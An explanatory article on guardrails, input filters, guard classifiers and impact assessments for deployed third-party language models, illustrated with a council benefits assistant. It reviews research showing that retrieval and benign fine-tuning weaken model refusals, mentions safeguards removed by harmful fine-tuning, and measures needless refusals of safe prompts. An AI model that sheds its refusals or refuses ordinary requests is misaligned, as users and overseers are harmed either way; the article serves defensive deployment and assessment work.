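# Guardrails and input restrictions that deployers add to third-party AI models, and their role in impact assessments

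## Models, deployers, guardrails and impact assessments

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence rely on a third-party model, meaning one that another organisation trained. They pay for access to it over the internet, or download its weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it themselves. A council, bank or hospital, for example, connects a large language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) to its own documents and software, and offers the result to staff or the public. The model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains and supplies the model. The deployer uses it in its own service, although EU law often calls the deployer the provider of an AI system.

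Deployers usually change the model or add controls around it. Some fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples, which can weaken the caution that the provider trained into it. Many set input restrictions, which limit who may use the system, on what subject, or with what text and files. Many also add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block, change or redirect an input, an output or an action. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues distinguish guardrails from safety training by when they act, in their 2025 review *Foundation Models as Guardrails*. Safety training alters the model's internal parameters before anyone uses it, whereas a guardrail inspects messages while the system runs, and its owner can update or replace it without retraining the model. This is much of the appeal for deployers, who usually have no say in how the provider trained the model.

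Governments and standards bodies now ask many deployers for an impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people and society. The deployer writes it before putting the system into use and revises it afterwards. The assessment has to cover guardrails, because the risk to people depends partly on whether the guardrails work.

### The path of a message

In a hypothetical case, a city council builds a benefits-advice assistant on a third-party model, and a claimant types, "I've just started working sixteen hours a week. Do I lose my housing support?"

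Access rules apply before the claimant can type anything. The council may admit only residents with an account, and cap the number of messages a day. Input checks then screen each message before it reaches the model. Some search for simple patterns. In DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of a British government chatbot from October 2025, the first check looks for text formatted like a phone number, an email address or a card number. If it finds any, the system rejects the question and tells the user. Other input checks are guard classifiers, which are models that score a text against a list of harms or a written policy.

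If the message passes, the system builds the text that the model will read. The claimant's question is only a small part of this text, which also includes the system prompt, standing instructions that the deployer has written to go in with every message. The council might use its system prompt to instruct the model to discuss only council benefits and never to promise that a claim will succeed.

Many systems also add documents by retrieval, and An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, set out the steps. A search program, the retriever, takes the question q and picks the k most relevant documents, D, from a collection. A template (written ⊕) joins an instruction i, the documents and the question into one input, and the model G generates the response:

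r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Without retrieval, the input is only an instruction and the question, and the model answers from what it learned in training. The council wants retrieval because this year's housing rates may be newer than the model's training data. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The model then either answers or refuses, and how readily it refuses depends mainly on the provider's safety training. Output checks screen the draft answer. The British chatbot runs each draft through a language model again to check for unwanted advice and problems with tone or quality, and the user sees only what passes. In some systems, the model's output goes to a tool instead of a person, which may open a case file, submit a form or start a payment. A check that allows or blocks such a step is called an action gate.

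NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a widely available guardrail toolkit, lists two more places for a check. A filter between the retriever and the model can remove untrusted documents, and rules applied to the whole conversation can keep it on a set course over many turns. Checks on inputs and outputs are still the most common.

Responsibility for these parts usually divides as follows, with the company that hosts the model sometimes standing in for the provider.

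| Stage | From the model provider or hosting platform | From the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Terms of use, account limits | Who may log in, and for what purpose |
| Input | General filters for harmful content and for attempts to defeat safeguards | Personal-data checks, subject limits |
| Prompt | The format that the model expects | System prompt, document collection, retriever |
| Model | Safety training, built-in refusals | Choice of model, any fine-tuning |
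| Output | General filters for harmful content | Checks against the deployer's own policy and documents |
| Action | A way for the model to request a tool | Permissions, action gates, human sign-off |

The division is less clear for filters. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, puts them in a separate "safety system" layer between the model and the deployer's prompt. Microsoft's Foundry platform filters both prompts and answers by default. The filter grades text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm at four levels of severity, and acts on anything rated medium or higher. A council that keeps the default settings therefore has a guardrail, but Microsoft tuned it for customers in general.

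### Why a general-purpose model needs limits

General settings suit the benefits assistant poorly because they can miss harmful answers and block legitimate messages. If the model confidently but wrongly tells the claimant that sixteen hours of work ends all housing support, a family may stop claiming money it needs for rent. Microsoft's four categories do not cover this error, since the answer contains no violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm. If another claimant writes that she has left a violent partner and has no income, a strict violence filter could block her message, even though such messages are ordinary and urgent for a benefits office.

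*SafePyramid* (2026) argues that developers generally build guardrails around a fixed list of risks, while the risks and standards that matter vary substantially from one application to another. Its benchmark tests how well guardrails follow custom rules. It pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies containing 61,699 rules, or about twenty per policy, which gives some idea of how detailed a tailored policy can be.

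Deployers can set some limits without a classifier. Microsoft also suggests choosing a simpler model for narrow tasks and designing the interface so that users can enter only certain subjects or types of input. A council could replace the open text box with a form for hours, rent and household size. This would prevent many risks, but it would also exclude claimants whose problems do not fit the form.

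### What an impact assessment is

The international standard for AI impact assessments is ISO/IEC 42005. It covers the effects that an AI system, in its foreseeable uses, may have on individuals, groups and society, and recommends assessment throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release (ISO, 2025). Australian government agencies have until 15 December 2026 to meet a requirement to assess AI uses that fall within national policy. Officials using the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, which supports that policy, gather information about the people a use will affect, including any needs or barriers they have, and about how long an impact would last and whether it could be reversed.

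An impact assessment covers a particular use of a model. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a paper on how to present these assessments, breaks a use into five components: its purpose, the deployer, the people subject to it, the technical capability and the domain. For the council, the purpose would be explaining benefit rules, the deployer would be the council itself, the people subject to the use would be claimants and their households, the capability would be answering questions from retrieved documents, and the domain would be social welfare. The same model used in a homework helper would need a different assessment.

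A test of the model is much narrower. The tester sends the model a set of prompts and counts how often it answers well, answers badly or refuses. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "AI model" for the components considered apart from any deployment and "AI system" for a model placed in an application. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) adds that "a system is not yet an impact", and argues that the most informative measure of a deployed system is usually what happened to the people it scored, flagged or advised. For the council, the share of correct answers describes the system, and the number of households that wrongly gave up a claim is an impact. This argument comes from auditors who study systems already in use. Before launch no such outcomes exist, so an early assessment has to rely on tests of the system and on what is known about its likely users.

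An impact assessment also differs from a risk register that lists only risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits, outages and bad press. If the assistant discourages people from claiming what they are owed, the council may lose nothing and even save money, so a register of the council's own risks could omit the harm. An impact assessment should rank it near the top. Each document can still inform the other. ISO/IEC (2025) expect an organisation to include foreseeable impacts on individuals and societies in its overall risk assessment, and the Digital Transformation Agency warns that its tool does not replace a comprehensive risk management plan.

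### Inherent and residual risk

Assessments commonly rate risk twice, before and after safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the level of risk before any new or additional controls, and residual risk as the level once those controls are in place. Officials estimate the likelihood and consequence of each kind of harm, then use a matrix to find the rating. Where they are uncertain or disagree, they choose the higher rating, and the highest rating in any category becomes the overall one. If every inherent risk is low, the assessment can end there with the approving officer's agreement, but any medium or high rating leads to the full assessment.

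The inherent risk rating therefore depends on what counts as a new control. The Australian definition of inherent risk assumes that "existing baseline or standard controls" are already working. With a third-party model, the provider's safety training plainly belongs to that baseline, and a platform's default filter arguably does. But a deployer that also described its own guardrails as standard could bring the inherent rating down to low and never reach the full assessment. It is safer to treat all of the deployer's own safeguards as new controls. Inherent risk is then the risk before those safeguards are counted, and residual risk is the risk that remains after counting them at their measured effectiveness.

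A guardrail's effect needs to be measured because residual risk depends on it. One definition of *residual risk* in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is the portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 questions to the council's assistant would draw a wrong statement about entitlement. An output check that stops three quarters of these statements leaves 50. If the council assumed without testing that the check stopped nearly all of them, it would record a residual risk close to zero while 50 claimants still got wrong answers.

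### The tested model and the system people meet

The provider evaluated its model, but people encounter the whole system. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations test the model with isolated prompts and ignore the interface and the users. System prompts, retrieval and guardrails then change the result, a view that Goh, Khoo and colleagues reached while testing applications inside their own organisation (*Measuring What Matters*, 2025). The deployer's additions can make the system safer than the model, but research on retrieval shows that they can also make it less safe.

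An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Retrieval markedly changed the behaviour of eight models, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. Dangerous documents explain only part of the rise, because the rate was still 7.9% when the retrieved paragraphs were harmless. Sometimes the model used harmless material to produce a harmful answer, as when it turned a passage on police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it drew on its own knowledge despite an instruction to use only the documents. These models are now old, and the effect varied among them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, stayed below 1% when the documents were safe.

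A newer experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separates the possible causes by giving five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models produced the most harmful responses when the answer was in the documents. All were safest with random documents, partly because they responded that they lacked the information, so a longer input alone does not cause the problem. With documents on the right topic but without the answer, three models fell back to roughly their original rate of harmful responses or below it, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed well above its own. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe with either kind of relevant document.

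These percentages should not be applied to a council's service. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, ran the benchmark once, and left out the input and output filters that a real service would probably have. Their three automated judges of harm also disagreed fairly often. The study is still relevant to a council because a good result without documents did not guarantee a good result with them. An and colleagues had found that the models that were safest alone were mostly the safest with retrieval too. The provider's test is therefore a reasonable guide when choosing a model, but a poor estimate of the finished system's risk.

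Retrieval can also help the deployer. An and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that had overcome a model's refusals without retrieval failed on the same model with retrieval. Prompts they tuned to the retrieved documents worked better, but still imperfectly, because a reworded question may bring up different documents.

Deployers who test whole applications tend to need their own test data. A pilot in Singapore matched 17 organisations that had built such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants most often used test data specific to the use, and seldom used ready-made benchmark questions except to check content safety in applications open to outsiders. Microsoft advises developers to measure harmful output before they add a safeguard and, where appropriate, to retest the modified system and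 compare the results. To test its own application, the council would need real questions about benefits, including some from claimants in distress, and would have to run them with its retrieval, prompt and filters in place.

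## Fine-tuning a third-party model and what it does to safety

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike adding a system prompt, a document collection or a filter, so it can alter the safety training that the rest of the system relies on. Deployers usually have ordinary reasons for doing it. The council might have 2,000 past enquiries with good answers from its benefits officers, and want the assistant to reply in the same plain style. Those examples would be harmless, but researchers have found many cases in which a model became more likely to answer harmful requests after training on harmless examples, and some in which it became less likely.

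### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the deployer collects pairs made up of a prompt x and the answer y that it would like to see. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of that answer. Training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer more probable, and repeats this across all the pairs, often several times. Each full pass is an epoch. The software is looking for the weights θ that maximise

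Σ log π_θ(y | x)

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y after prompt x. If the examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in this sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

Adjusting every weight in a model with billions of them takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the tuned model uses

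W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Suppose W is 4096 by 4096, or about 16.8 million values. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. Each holds 65,536 values, so LoRA trains 131,072 values instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1%. The product BA is the same size as W, so the software can add it to W.

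This means fine-tuning takes little compute. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a model of 3.35 billion weights at rank 16 by training 30.2 million values. One run of three epochs on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on a laptop.

### Downloaded weights and providers' interfaces

A deployer that has downloaded the weights chooses the rank, scale, examples and number of epochs, and nobody else checks the result. A deployer that tunes through a provider's interface uploads its examples and receives a private version of the model, which the provider hosts. Either route may change the deployer's legal duties.

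Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. They could set the batch size, the number of epochs and the random seed, but OpenAI did not specify the training method. One run on about 14,600 examples cost $37.95. According to the log, OpenAI then evaluated the new model against its usage policies for about 13 minutes before letting the researchers query it.

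Providers may also screen the uploaded examples for harmful content. This helps against a customer who wants to remove the safeguards, but not against accidental damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples pass such filters even when they weaken safety, and cites earlier experiments in which 100 of them were enough to severely weaken a model's refusals.

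### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, both models gave more harmful responses on average afterwards.

Those models are now obsolete, but the effect has recurred in later ones. A common measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.7% to between about 54% and 84% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or a set of coding tasks.

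One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training for a new task overwrites weights that an old skill depended on. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals this way and adapts methods designed to prevent forgetting. However, in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the tuned model still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, even though its refusals no longer followed from it. Given one of each, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity would rank the harmful request higher more than 999 times in 1,000.

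Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safety Offset Learning* that fine-tuning might make a model refuse less in general by teaching it to answer harmless prompts it would once have refused. A benefits office's records could plausibly contain such prompts, since claimants write about violence, debt and addiction.

Two experiments suggest that the damage to safety depends on how the weights are changed. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then tuned it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose only slightly, and far less than it did with the human-written answers from Dolly or the original Alpaca answers. The new content or style of the examples seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced a LoRA correction with random numbers of the same overall size and detected no rise in harmful answers, whereas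 the trained correction had raised them by 14 percentage points in one language.

### How much the effect varies

How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the model and the training examples. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate across seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Mathematics problems lowered the rate by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, and general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Coding examples barely affected one model but lowered another's rate by 64.5 points. The researchers work for Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the paper's repair software, but that interest does not easily explain the spread of results.

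Language adds more variation. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 harmless English examples, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Irish. They fine-tuned six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in each of the nine languages, using three random seeds and two training lengths, which produced 324 tuned models. The six original models and 27 runs with other settings brought the total to 357. They tested each model on 440 harmful requests covering 44 topics, in English and in the language of its fine-tuning.

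The three smallest models show how far results can diverge. These are harmful-compliance rates on the English requests, after one epoch:

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned in English | Tuned in Portuguese | Tuned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The fall for Qwen may not mean that the model became safer. The tuned model also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it was becoming worse at answering anything.

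Hawkins and colleagues found that tuning the larger Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English. After tuning in Portuguese, however, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. A council that checked only the English version of a multilingual assistant could miss a change like this. A test of general ability would not have revealed it either, because changes in ability and safety were not consistently related.

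The main experiment used a strong correction, with α/r set to 8. At a lower setting of 2, Gemma-3-1B complied with 37% to 45% of the English requests, much less than in the table but still above its starting rate. Deployers can therefore limit the damage somewhat through their training settings.

### How far to trust the measurements

Automated judges produced nearly all of these figures. Hawkins and colleagues, for instance, translated non-English answers into English for a judge to score. If fine-tuning changes how a model writes, the judge's scores may reflect the new style as well as any new harm.

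Nikkumbh and colleagues checked for this with human readers. They tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. A guard classifier then scored its answers to 291 harmful prompts. The share of Korean answers it flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three runs, with no detected change in English. Leaving Korean out of the training examples made no detectable difference to the Korean result, so a deployer that tests only the languages it trained on could miss such a change.

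Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had produced them. All three detected a rise, estimated at 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40% to 75% of the guard classifier's figure of 14.1. A team member who also read Korean answers detected no rise. The classifier also flagged more of the tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, by 5.5 points, which may explain part of the gap. However, nobody read those answers, and some may have been worse than the original model's.

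The readers agreed less about a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The share of Korean answers that were flagged went from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of four readers detected a rise, and the team calls the effect "likely but not established".

The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on the test questions and on the judge that scores the answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) put 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmark sets to models they had tuned at the National Research Council Canada. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set and less safe on another. As training on Alpaca continued, one small Llama model complied with more requests according to one judge, while another judge rated fewer of its answers harmful. Compliance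 and harmfulness are different measures, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with a safe explanation.

Some models trained to answer multiple-choice questions began answering every prompt, including the harmful ones, with a single letter. The judge labelled many of these letters unsafe, which probably explains much of one Qwen model's apparent rise in harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%. Single-letter answers would not help anyone commit a crime, but they would be useless to a claimant. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether answers still make sense as well as whether they are safe.

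Chance also affects the result. Fraser and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times, changing only the random seed, and after four epochs harmful compliance ranged from 73% to 82%. A single comparison before and after tuning could therefore mislead a deployer if the true change is small. Deployers would get a much better estimate by repeating the tests in every language they serve and having people read a sample of the answers.

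### Medical and financial models

Models are often fine-tuned for medicine, where bad answers can injure people. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between doctors and patients. Its score on medical questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. For example, it began to answer questions about making illegal substances. A hospital that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

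Other studies have found similar losses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen models they were built on. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a model tuned with ordinary LoRA did slightly better at its task than one tuned with a method designed to protect refusals, but lost far more of its refusals, across medical, mathematical and general examples.

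Aloe-Beta, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, appears to be an exception. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that unsafe answers fell from 59.7% before medical tuning to 23.9% after it, and attributes this to safety examples in the training data. UltraMedical, another medical model from the same family, became less safe by 59.6 points. The Aloe-Beta comparison needs care because the paper names the "base" Llama model as its starting point. A base model normally lacks the chat version's safety training, so it has fewer refusals to lose and more room to improve.

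Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, got the opposite result for both families. They gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. UltraMedical models broke medical-ethics principles less often than their general counterparts, while Aloe models broke them more often. Across 14 pairs of medical and general models, the medical model was safer in seven, and medical fine-tuning had no significant overall effect.

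The difference between the tasks may explain some of this conflict. Every Llama model in the robot test violated the principles more than 60% of the time, so medical tuning had little caution to remove from the general versions. A model can also refuse to write something dangerous yet issue a dangerous command to a machine. A hospital cannot tell from the label "medical" whether a tuned model is safe. It would need to compare the model with the exact version it was tuned from, on the task it will perform.

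Refusal tests also miss some harms. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which a patient contradicted the clinical evidence, for example by denying any drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver disease. Qwen3-8B abandoned 27% of its initially correct judgements, while a medically tuned version abandoned half (14 of 28). This is one pair of models and a small set of cases, but such an error could reach a patient without anyone making a harmful request.

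A general safety test can miss the harm that matters most to the people affected. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to breach fair-lending rules, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. An impact assessment that used the general figure would have recorded a small change and missed a serious risk of discrimination against applicants.

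### Repairs and needless refusals

The simplest fix is to include refusals in the training examples. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals that the original Tiny Aya model had given to harmful prompts, and added five copies of each to the 1,800 harmless examples. The model was then trained on the council-style task and on refusing at the same time.

Gradient surgery intervenes in the training itself. At each step, the software calculates a direction g in which to move the weights to improve the task, and a direction s that would preserve the refusals. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, it removes the part of g that points against s:

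g' = g − ((g · s) / (s · s)) s

The weights then move along g', which still improves performance on the task but no longer works directly against the refusals. In the Tiny Aya experiment, this added about 14% to the training time.

Both methods prevented much, but not all, of the rise in flagged Korean answers. The ranges below cover three runs of each method. Needless refusals are refusals of safe English prompts that sound alarming.

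| Version of Tiny Aya | Korean answers flagged | Needless refusals in English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5–19.2% | 6.0–7.2% |
| Gradient surgery | 8.2–10.7% | 7.6–10.8% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.2–9.3% | 14.0–15.2% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2–8.9% | 13.2–15.2% |

Mixing in refusals five times produced the fewest flagged answers, but the model then refused about one safe prompt in seven. For the council, those prompts could include a claimant's message about leaving a violent partner. Gradient surgery looks like the better trade-off here, although on Granite it raised needless refusals from 9.6% to between 22% and 25%. The advantage of mixing may also be smaller than it seems, because the refusals came from the same benchmark as the test prompts and no human read the repaired models' answers.

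Deployers with access to the weights can also patch a model after training, using methods such as SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA compares the chat version of a model with the version that preceded its safety training, and uses the difference as a guide to how the weights encode safety. It then adjusts the parts of the LoRA correction that depart too far from that guide. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the safest setting cut harmful answers from a mathematics-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 6.9% to 2.5%, but reduced its accuracy from 68% to 50%. A gentler setting kept accuracy at 68% with 3.2% harmful answers. On a Qwen model tuned for science questions, however, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy and raised harmful answers from 5.7% to 6.6% or 9.7%, depending on the setting.

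These patches rely on safety occupying a fairly distinct part of the weights, which researchers dispute. They also need careful calibration. Seth and colleagues raised their clinical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% in under five seconds, with no loss of medical accuracy, but the refusal rate had been 87.0% before fine-tuning. In a separate run, a patch applied at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

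A reminder in the prompt takes much less work, but it is a poor substitute. When Nakao and Takemoto added instructions to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that had done worst in their robot test, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7% to 96%.

A deployer that fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface may have few of these options. It can include refusals in the training examples it uploads, but it cannot patch the weights because it does not hold them, and it can use gradient surgery only if the provider offers it.

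### Larger models and commercial interfaces

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Size alone does not seem to determine how fine-tuning affects safety. When Hawkins and colleagues tuned three models with 8 to 14 billion weights at the cautious setting, the Llama model again complied with more harmful English requests, and the two Qwen models again complied with fewer. In *JMedEthicBench*, the larger medical model lost more safety than the smaller one. In the robot test, the medical version of Gemma with 4 billion weights was less safe than its general counterpart, but the version with 27 billion was safer.

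Tuning a model through a provider's interface can affect safety differently from tuning downloaded weights. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, it became safer on average, although the same data had made both of their open models much less safe. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after training, but could not separate the effect of these from that of the tuning. The version tuned on Dolly still produced a death threat and a sexual insult, which the researchers had not seen from the original model.

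This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model, released in July 2024 and, by unconfirmed estimates, with only about 8 billion weights. Earlier commercial models did worse. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after fine-tuning on harmless data, and another team removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 deliberately harmful examples. Providers can change their checks at any time, and a deployer that cannot see those checks has to rely on its own tests of the tuned model.

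## Restricting what goes into the model

A deployer that cannot change a model's weights, or prefers not to, can still control what reaches the model. Simple restrictions such as a login are predictable but crude, while restrictions that depend on the input's meaning can catch more but make mistakes that are harder to foresee.

### Accounts, ages and message limits

Access limits depend mainly on who is sending the message. The software checks whether the person has an account, what age is on record and how many messages they have sent that day, then allows or blocks the chat. It can similarly check a message's length and block it if it is too long. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends watching for unusually large queries, which can increase the deployer's costs or destabilise the model.

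The council can test these rules easily because the same facts always produce the same result, but the facts can be wrong or misleading. A user may enter a false date of birth, a family may share one login, and a charity worker helping several claimants may send forty legitimate messages in a morning. Requiring an account also excludes people who cannot prove their identity online, some of whom may need benefits urgently.

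### Patterns for personal data

A pattern rule identifies text by its format. A British National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and usually a final letter, so software can find one without interpreting the sentence around it. FINOS considers these rules effective for well-defined items like email addresses and specific company terms, but less effective for private information in general. The sentence "I'm the woman with the guide dog on Mill Lane" could identify a claimant to many people in her town, but it matches no pattern. The rules can also catch harmless text, such as an eleven-digit case reference that looks much like a phone number.

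*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that looks for 13 categories of personal information and uses the surrounding text to assess how sensitive each item is. A separate policy manager then applies the deployer's chosen response, such as masking the item or showing a warning.

GOV.UK Chat rejects the whole question, but the council could instead replace a phone number with a neutral label and let the rest of the message through. Masking would cause problems if the answer depended on the missing detail, such as a date of birth in a question about pension-age benefits. When another company hosts the model, the check has to run before the message leaves the council's own systems, to keep the personal data from leaving with it.

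### How a guard classifier works

A pattern rule cannot distinguish a threat from a report of one. Guard classifiers score the whole text to try to make this distinction. Some give a separate score for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and compare each score with its own threshold. OpenGuardrails, an open-source product, gives one score for all the categories the deployer has switched on.

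Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the calculation. The classifier is a language model trained to begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, it assigns each word a raw number, z, and the system converts the two numbers into a probability:

p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The system treats the text as unsafe if p_unsafe is at least the threshold, τ. Suppose a claimant writes that her former partner has threatened to burn the house down, and the classifier assigns 1.2 to "unsafe" and 0.8 to "safe". Then p_unsafe is about 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would block her message, but a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. The score measures how strongly the classifier favours "unsafe" over "safe", not the probability that anyone will come to harm. The deployer has to use its own messages to find out how reliable a given score is.

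A deployer can also set two thresholds. The council might block messages that score above 0.9, pass those below 0.5, and add a warning or a helpline number to the replies to those in between. The claimant would then see the number of a domestic abuse service and still get her benefits question answered.

Wang and Li's product, OpenGuardrails, lets deployers change the categories and the threshold with each request. A bank might concentrate on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site might switch off the filter for political content. Wang and Li contrast this with Qwen3Guard, a guard classifier that labels borderline text "controversial". It has only two modes: strict, which treats all controversial text as unsafe, and loose, which treats it all as safe. Wang works for the company behind OpenGuardrails, but the criticism is reasonable, because a council could not use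 those two modes to be strict about borderline sexual content and lenient about borderline violence.

Deployers that rent a filter may have even less control. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) notes that some commercial interfaces do not return the filter's probability scores, which a deployer needs to calculate how accuracy would change at other thresholds.

### Fixed lists of harms and written policies

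Classifiers also differ in where their definition of harm comes from. Developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not trained on the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from similarities among the examples, and changing the rules means retraining it.

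OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, checks text against a written policy that the deployer supplies and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A council's fraud policy, for instance, might prohibit requests for help with hiding income but permit questions from people who think they have made a mistake. A general fraud category could flag "I forgot to declare some wages, what happens now?" even though the council wants to hear from that person.

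OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends that such a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a page. The model can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens, but adding more policies to one prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

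OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons through a policy, and that the reasoning takes more time and computing power. In its own systems, OpenAI often runs a small, fast classifier first and uses the slower model only on the texts that the classifier flags. The slower model therefore never checks a harmful message that the classifier misses.

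Rules with exceptions are harder for guardrails to apply. In *SafePyramid*, guardrails had to name every rule that a conversation broke, typically five or six. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when each rule stood alone, but in only 2.0% once some rules had exceptions or extra conditions. Blocking a message is less demanding, since a filter can stop it after noticing only one broken rule. However, mistakes about exceptions are likely to matter for benefits, where most rules have exceptions. *SafePyramid* found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, and overlooked context that ruled it out.

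Checking one rule at a time, with the related exceptions listed beside it, raised the figure from 2.0% to 42.3%. A deployer could therefore split a long policy into short checks, but would have to run the model many more times. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster approach, in which a model selects the relevant part of a tree of policies and then judges the text against that part alone. The two steps together took 240 milliseconds on average. The model selected the right part in 93.1% of test cases. When it selects the wrong part, it can judge a message against the wrong rules.

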